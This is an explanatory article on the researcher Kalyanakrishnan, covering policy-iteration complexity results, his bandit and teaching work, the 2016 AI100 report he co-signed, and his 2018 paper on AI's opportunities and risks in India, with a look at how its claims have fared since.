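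The condition on rewards turned out to be necessary. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, September 2026) constructs deterministic problems with two actions per state on which Howard's version takes exponentially many rounds. The policies change like a binary counter, from 0000 to 0001 to 0010 and so on, and the method has to go through the whole count. This also answers a question that Kalyanakrishnan, Mall and Goyal listed as open in 2016, whether Howard's version can need exponentially many rounds with only two actions per state. Only a year earlier, *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025) had raised the lower bound for long-run average rewards to roughly the size of the input.

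Such problems are unlikely to come up in practice. Zhong and Ye's construction uses 118 states for each digit of the counter, plus nine more, so forcing a million rounds takes about 2,400 states. The number of digits in the rewards grows with the number of states, and the discount factor is within 1/4ⁿ of 1. Earlier researchers had already proved that the number of rounds is polynomial for a fixed discount factor.

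Zhong and Ye also showed that some problems still need a number of rounds exponential in n^(1/4) when the rewards are whole numbers below 4n. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan's upper bound has roughly n^(1/2) in the exponent, so the worst case lies between the two. The gap is wider for problems with chance, where Hansen's φⁿ conjecture remains unproved and the best upper bound for Howard's version is still on the order of 2ⁿ/n. Zhong and Ye used generative AI for some derivations and for checking proofs, and verified the mathematics themselves.

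There are other ways to find the best policy. Dantzig's rule switches one state per round, the one with the largest immediate gain. In round 1 of the bicycle problem, riding gains 12 points with a good bicycle and 6 with a worn one, so the rule switches only the good state and reaches the best policy at once. On deterministic problems it needs only polynomially many rounds, whatever the discount. Problems that involve chance can be solved by linear programming, the standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints, because any MDP can be written in that form. In 2026 OpenAI solved the long-standing problem of finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the numbers involved. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* covers the result. The algorithm gives a fast method for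 planning in general, but it doesn't answer the questions about policy iteration.

### Sampling and applied work

Kalyanakrishnan's later work on sampling changes what the learner has to find. LUCB, his 2012 algorithm, samples every arm at least once, which is impractical when there are millions. In his 2019 paper with Arghya Roy Chaudhuri, the learner settles for any few of the better arms, which can make the total number irrelevant: 44 arms drawn at random include at least one from the top tenth with 99% probability, whether there are a thousand arms or a billion. A 2022 paper is about finding the mode, the most common value in a population, such as the party with the most supporters, when the learner can't choose what to sample, only when to stop. In 2025 Kalyanakrishnan returned to MDPs with work on certainty equivalence, which means estimating the probabilities and rewards from samples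 and then planning as if the estimates were exact. If a good bicycle became worn after 27 of 100 rides, the commuter would plan with a probability of 0.27. The work addresses how many samples she needs before the resulting policy is probably close to the best.

His applied collaborations include work on chemical reactions in 2024 and a 2025 survey of hybrids of reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation in finance. The CMA-ES algorithm from his thesis is a form of evolutionary computation. The bibliography site csauthors.net also lists a 2017 paper on scheduling work inside graphics processors and a 2024 paper on detecting railway deadlocks in time proportional to the size of the problem. In a deadlock, trains block one another so that none can move.

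### Teaching

Kalyanakrishnan's main course is CS 747, Foundations of Intelligent and Learning Agents. It covers bandits, planning in MDPs and reinforcement learning, and students have to program many of the algorithms themselves. On ecosyste.ms, one student's assignments from autumn 2017 are tagged with several bandit algorithms, linear programming and three kinds of policy iteration. Kalyanakrishnan had published one of them, batch-switching policy iteration, the year before. A student who reviewed the autumn 2023 course on the Mech DAMP Blog called the programming assignments "challenging but totally worth it" and recommended taking a probability course first.

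The lectures have also reached people outside the institute through SWAYAM Prabha, a group of Indian educational television channels. Stone used Kalyanakrishnan's bandit slides in his 2024 course at Austin.

CS 748 is a project-based course in which students also read and review research papers. In February 2023, Mittal (2023) reviewed Mansour and Singh's paper on policy iteration. That paper is the starting point for much of Kalyanakrishnan's research with his own students.

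## The AI100 panel and the case for planning AI around India

In 2016, Kalyanakrishnan and 16 others wrote the first AI100 report, which covers the effects of AI on society in a typical North American city. In a 2018 paper on AI's effects on society in India, he and three co-authors warned that ideas developed for other countries may work badly there.

### How the panel worked

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of experts to discuss the long-term effects of AI on society. The response led him to design AI100, a study that would repeat the exercise about every five years for at least a century. The study began at Stanford in late 2014. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, chaired the Standing Committee that directs it.

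Grosz and Stone (2018) recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the committee expected to have several years to prepare, but soon shortened the schedule because AI was attracting so much public attention. In the summer of 2015 the committee recruited Stone, Kalyanakrishnan's doctoral adviser, to chair the first panel, and together they chose its members. Most of the 17 members were AI researchers, but the panel also included an economist and a law professor. Fourteen worked in the United States and one each in Canada, Israel and India. Grosz and Stone don't explain why they chose Kalyanakrishnan, but they wanted a mix of regions and career stages, and he was working in India less than four years after his doctorate. They concede that haste left the panel less varied in geography and field than it should have been.

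The committee asked the panel to forecast how AI might change city life by 2030, and what engineering, legal and policy work those changes would require. It chose cities because many AI technologies are likely to come together there. It limited the study to North America because the panel didn't have time to cover the variety of cities elsewhere adequately. This choice also left out military uses of AI.

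The members held brainstorming sessions online, drafted the sections in one day at a conference in February 2016, and settled the main messages at another conference that July. (Grosz and Stone date the July meeting to 2017, which must be a mistake, since the report came out in September 2016.) Kerry Tremain, who was not on the panel, helped with the editing. The report lists the members only as a group, and Grosz and Stone don't say who drafted what, so the report is evidence only of what Kalyanakrishnan was willing to sign. Even the passage on reinforcement learning, his own field, could be the work of Stone or someone else.

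### What the panel concluded

In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel looked back 15 years and ahead 15 in eight domains.

| Domain | Main difficulty | What the panel expected |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Safe, reliable hardware | Self-driving cars soon commonplace; fewer car owners and longer commutes |
| Home and service robots | Safe, reliable hardware | Robots that deliver parcels and clean offices, with high costs keeping them to narrow jobs |
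| Healthcare | Working smoothly with human experts | Better health for millions, if doctors and patients trust the systems |
| Education | Working smoothly with human experts | Personal tutoring on a large scale, alongside human teachers |
| Low-resource communities | Public trust | Help with problems such as finding children at risk of lead poisoning |
| Public safety and security | Public trust | Heavy police use of cameras, drones and crime prediction |
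| Employment and workplace | Fear that machines will push people aside | Loss of tasks more than whole jobs in the near term |
| Entertainment | Less contact between people | More interactive and personalised entertainment |

The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and the members thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future. They didn't expect near-term systems to choose to harm people, though they accepted that people could use AI to do harm. They went further in the overview, writing that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

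The panel's claim about imminent danger covers only the near future. Its reason was that every AI system of the time was built for a particular kind of task and had taken years of specialised work. The claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible has no time limit, and the overview gives no argument for it. This claim presumably refers to machines that surpass people at nearly everything and act on their own, since the panel also mentions programs that outdo people at a single task by scheduling thousands of flights a day faster than people could.

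The panel's reason is weaker now. Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction in 2018, but a single language model can now write programs, translate, and answer questions about medicine or tax. Grosz and Stone also explain that the panel gave little weight to opinions it thought too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment by people close to the technology. As a result, readers learn little about why some researchers were more worried.

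The panel made three recommendations on policy:

- **Expertise in government.** Officials who can't assess an AI system may block a useful one, or approve a dangerous one on the word of the company selling it.
- **Freedom to investigate.** American laws on computer fraud and copyright left it unclear whether academics and journalists could take a company's AI system apart to test it for bias or security flaws. The panel wanted such obstacles removed.
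- **More money for research on AI's social effects**, from both public and private sources and across disciplines.

The panel opposed regulating "AI" in general, because the term has no clear definition and the risks of a driverless car have little in common with those of a program that approves loans. It preferred separate rules for each industry. Its view of how to write those rules drew on a comparison of privacy laws co-written by Deirdre Mulligan, who sat on the Standing Committee. Detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. Companies in the United States and Germany, where legal goals were vaguer but transparency requirements were tough, had taken more responsibility for privacy.

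The panel also worried about who would benefit from AI. It noted that people who didn't speak English would be at a disadvantage if speech translation worked only in English, and that some speech recognition worked badly for women and for people with accents. It wanted a public debate on how to share the wealth that AI creates.

### A plan for India from the bottom up

*Opportunities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in India* (2018) took up such questions for a country with a sixth of the world's population. Kalyanakrishnan wrote it with Rahul Alex Panicker, Sarayu Natarajan and Shreya Rao for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Panicker was at Embrace Innovations, a medical-device company, Natarajan was at the King's India Institute in London, and Rao was at a law firm and at Azim Premji University. The four don't state who wrote which parts, though Rao may have supplied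 the material on tax law and Panicker some of that on healthcare. The paper is still a better guide to Kalyanakrishnan's views than the AI100 report, because it has only four authors and his name comes first.

The authors mainly argue that India should plan its use of AI from the bottom up, starting from its own social, political, cultural and economic conditions. They cite earlier writers who found it inefficient or even dangerous to copy what had worked abroad. Indian officials and engineers would naturally want to do so because India was behind many other countries in technology. The authors mention AI100's "typical North American city" as a precedent for studying AI from one fixed place, and they knew of no study of similar scope for India. They also acknowledge that AI may be the wrong tool for several of the country's problems.

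#### Languages

India has over 700 languages, and at least 20 of them have more than a million native speakers. According to the paper, 87% of Indians could not read it because it is in English. Software that translates or understands speech could help, but in 2017 it worked much less well in Indian languages.

For example, they gave Google Translate two English sentences on October 27, 2017. Sita is a common name for a woman and Ram for a man.

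| English sentence | Hindi result | Tamil result |
|---|---|---|
| Sita saw her spouse. | Sita saw her husband. | Sita saw her wife. |
| Ram saw his spouse. | Ram saw his husband. | Ram saw his wife. |

India had no same-sex marriage, so the authors judged two of the four results almost certainly wrong. The program seems to have used one fixed word for "spouse" in each language, regardless of the name. Two sentences are too few to measure the quality of a translation service, and the authors say they knew of no systematic study.

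They blamed a shortage of text. Translation programs learn from large collections of sentences in two or more languages. A public collection for 11 European languages had tens of millions of words in each, while researchers on Indian languages had about a hundredth as much. A common workaround is to use a language with plenty of data as a bridge to one with little. The authors accepted that as a short-term measure but saw no long-term substitute for collecting data in the Indian languages themselves. They suggested starting with easier goals than translation, such as search, speech interfaces, and subtitles in the language of the video, which help people learn to read.

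#### Public records

Indian governments publish many records that are hard to analyse. The paper's example is income tax appeals. A taxpayer who disputes an assessment can appeal to a commissioner, and the case can then go to a tribunal, a High Court and finally the Supreme Court. The appeals pending in March 2015 were as follows.

| Level | Pending appeals | Average amount in dispute (million rupees) |
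|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | 232,000 | 16 |
| Tribunal | 37,506 | 39 |
| High Courts | 34,281 | 10.9 |
| Supreme Court | 5,661 | 8.2 |

The average size of the disputes falls sharply after the tribunal, though one would expect the largest to go furthest. The authors write that it "drops by a third" between the tribunal and the High Courts, but by their figures it drops *to* less than a third. The government may often appeal small cases to set a precedent, or a flood of recent cases still waiting at the lower levels may distort the averages.

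Either explanation should have been easy to check, but the authors found that nobody knew how many appeals the government and taxpayers each filed, how often each side won, how much money each side's appeals involved, or how long a case took from start to finish. The tribunal and the courts kept their records on separate websites in different formats, and the judgments were written in ordinary prose. In one, the taxpayer challenged an addition of 15,609 rupees for municipal taxes and another of 480,000 rupees for rent. A program could get the total in dispute, 495,609 rupees, only by identifying both amounts in the sentence and adding them.

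The authors thought it feasible to train a program to do this, although they did not build one. This is their most convincing proposal, because the task is narrow, the records already exist, and anyone can check the answers by reading a sample of judgments.

#### Healthcare

The World Health Organization's thresholds for an adequate health workforce ranged from 22.8 to 59.4 skilled workers per 10,000 people. India had about 15.2, so it needed 50% more workers to reach even the lowest threshold. The shortage was worse outside the cities, where few doctors wanted to work.

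The authors hoped that AI could help the available staff do more. They cited a computer-controlled microscope that detected malaria as accurately as an expert, and a study in which premature babies' heart rate and breathing in their first hours predicted illness about as well as invasive laboratory tests. These results are promising, but the authors cited no trial of such a tool in an Indian clinic. They also cautioned that poor health can come from bad schooling, corruption or medical debt, which better diagnosis won't fix.

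The Indian government now has a strategy with a similar aim, the Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Public Health (SAHI). At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *MedTech and AI Innovations in Public Health Systems*, the official Saurabh Jain described how AI tools, including some for X-ray images, could make up for the lack of specialists in rural areas.

### Four risks and the proposed remedies

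The authors' first worry was jobs. They cited a 2014 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that machine learning and speech recognition could affect 6 to 8 million Indian clerks, sales staff and customer service workers. Many of these workers support relatives, so job losses would affect whole families. The authors thought a crisis could come within a few years.

They also feared that AI would learn caste prejudice. Indian names and addresses often reveal caste and religion. In an earlier field experiment, economists had found that employers discriminated by caste when handling applications for call-centre jobs. If a company trains a program on past decisions like those, the program can learn to favour the same names, even without being told anyone's caste. The authors saw the same danger in decisions about loans and bail.

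The concern about women was partly about access. Women in South Asia were 38% less likely than men to own a mobile phone, and in rural India phones accounted for 60% of internet access, so services delivered by phone would reach more men than women. Men also dominated the Indian software industry, so they would probably build most of the AI that everyone else used.

Finally, private companies would pay for much of the early development and would direct it toward profitable uses. The authors doubted that Google would give translation from Tamil to Hindi the same priority as translation from English to Mandarin, and they expected poor people in general to be served last.

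As remedies, they wanted the government to publish its records in a structured form and called for open data sets on language, health, crops and markets. They also wanted women, rural communities and speakers of minority languages to learn how to build and maintain AI systems for their own needs. Local speakers would have noticed the "Ram's husband" error at once, but would have needed data and training to correct the program.

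The paper also proposed research centres, competitions and, to attract students, an Indian counterpart to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten top players at the board game Go. It compared AI to electricity, which needs electricians as well as electrical engineers, and suggested that training many people to build simple applications might offset some of the job losses. It also encouraged start-ups. Investors had put just over $100 million into Indian AI start-ups since 2014, compared with over $4 billion in the United States and $3 billion in China.

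Several of these measures would have to come from the top, which is slightly at odds with the thesis. The authors answer that India needs both approaches. A larger weakness is that the remedies don't match the risks very well. The authors describe in some detail how a program could discriminate by caste but don't propose testing programs for such discrimination. They cover safety standards, privacy, liability and ethics committees in a single sentence at the end.

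### Three of the claims, eight years later

The authors were right about the need for data in Indian languages. In 2019 Mitesh Khapra co-founded AI4Bharat, a project at IIT Madras that builds open data sets and tools for these languages. The project supplied about 80% of the data behind Bhashini, the government's programme for offering digital services in local languages, according to People Matters, which cites *TIME* magazine. The Supreme Court has used AI4Bharat's resources to translate documents. Khapra said that Indian doctoral students in language technology used to end up working on English, but with these data sets "Indian students are working on Indian problems", in a remark reprinted in Free Press Journal's *Who Is Mitesh Khapra?*.

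Some of this work is done at Kalyanakrishnan's own institute. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, a professor at IIT Bombay, is the founding director of BharatGen, a government-backed project launched in October 2024. Its models handle text, speech and images of documents in at least 22 Indian languages, according to Cypher's conference profile *Ganesh Ramakrishnan*. That is about 3% of the languages spoken in India, though it is close to the number that the 2018 paper credits with over a million native speakers. The number of languages doesn't show how well the models work in each. BharatGen also builds its large models from small, carefully chosen data sets, a sign that the shortage of text persists.

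The authors' doubts about private companies seem less justified. Universities and the government did much of the groundwork, as the authors would have expected, but People Matters reports that global technology companies then used AI4Bharat's data to improve their products in Hindi, Marathi and other widely spoken languages. The doubts may still be justified for languages with fewer speakers.

The warning about jobs is harder to judge. The investor Vinod Khosla accepts that AI will replace India's outsourcing and IT services industry within five years, according to Digital Watch's *Invest India Fireside Chat*. He suggests that the companies switch to helping others adopt AI, which is similar to the 2018 idea of training electricians. Johannes Zutt of the World Bank is more hopeful. According to Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth*, he said that AI could make workers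 more effective in the 15–16% of South Asian jobs that it strongly complements.

Neither of them counted jobs already lost. Carnegie India, a think tank, sees plenty of speculation about AI and employment in India but far less clarity about what is already changing. If AI had taken the jobs of several million clerks and call-centre workers within a few years of 2018, the effect would be clearer. So the authors probably predicted the crisis too early, though they may still be right that it is coming.

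### Kalyanakrishnan's own statements

The 2018 paper doesn't discuss the possibility of people losing control of AI. It covers risks that arise from Indian society, so the omission is weak evidence of what Kalyanakrishnan or his coauthors thought about it. He had signed the AI100 panel's reassurances a little over a year earlier, but he was one of 17 members, and the reassurances were about the AI of 2016.

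There is no known interview, talk or signed statement in which he gives his own view on the dangers of AI. VIDWAN lists no professional memberships or community roles for him, although its entry has other gaps. It is not known whether recent language models have changed his mind about anything in the two documents.
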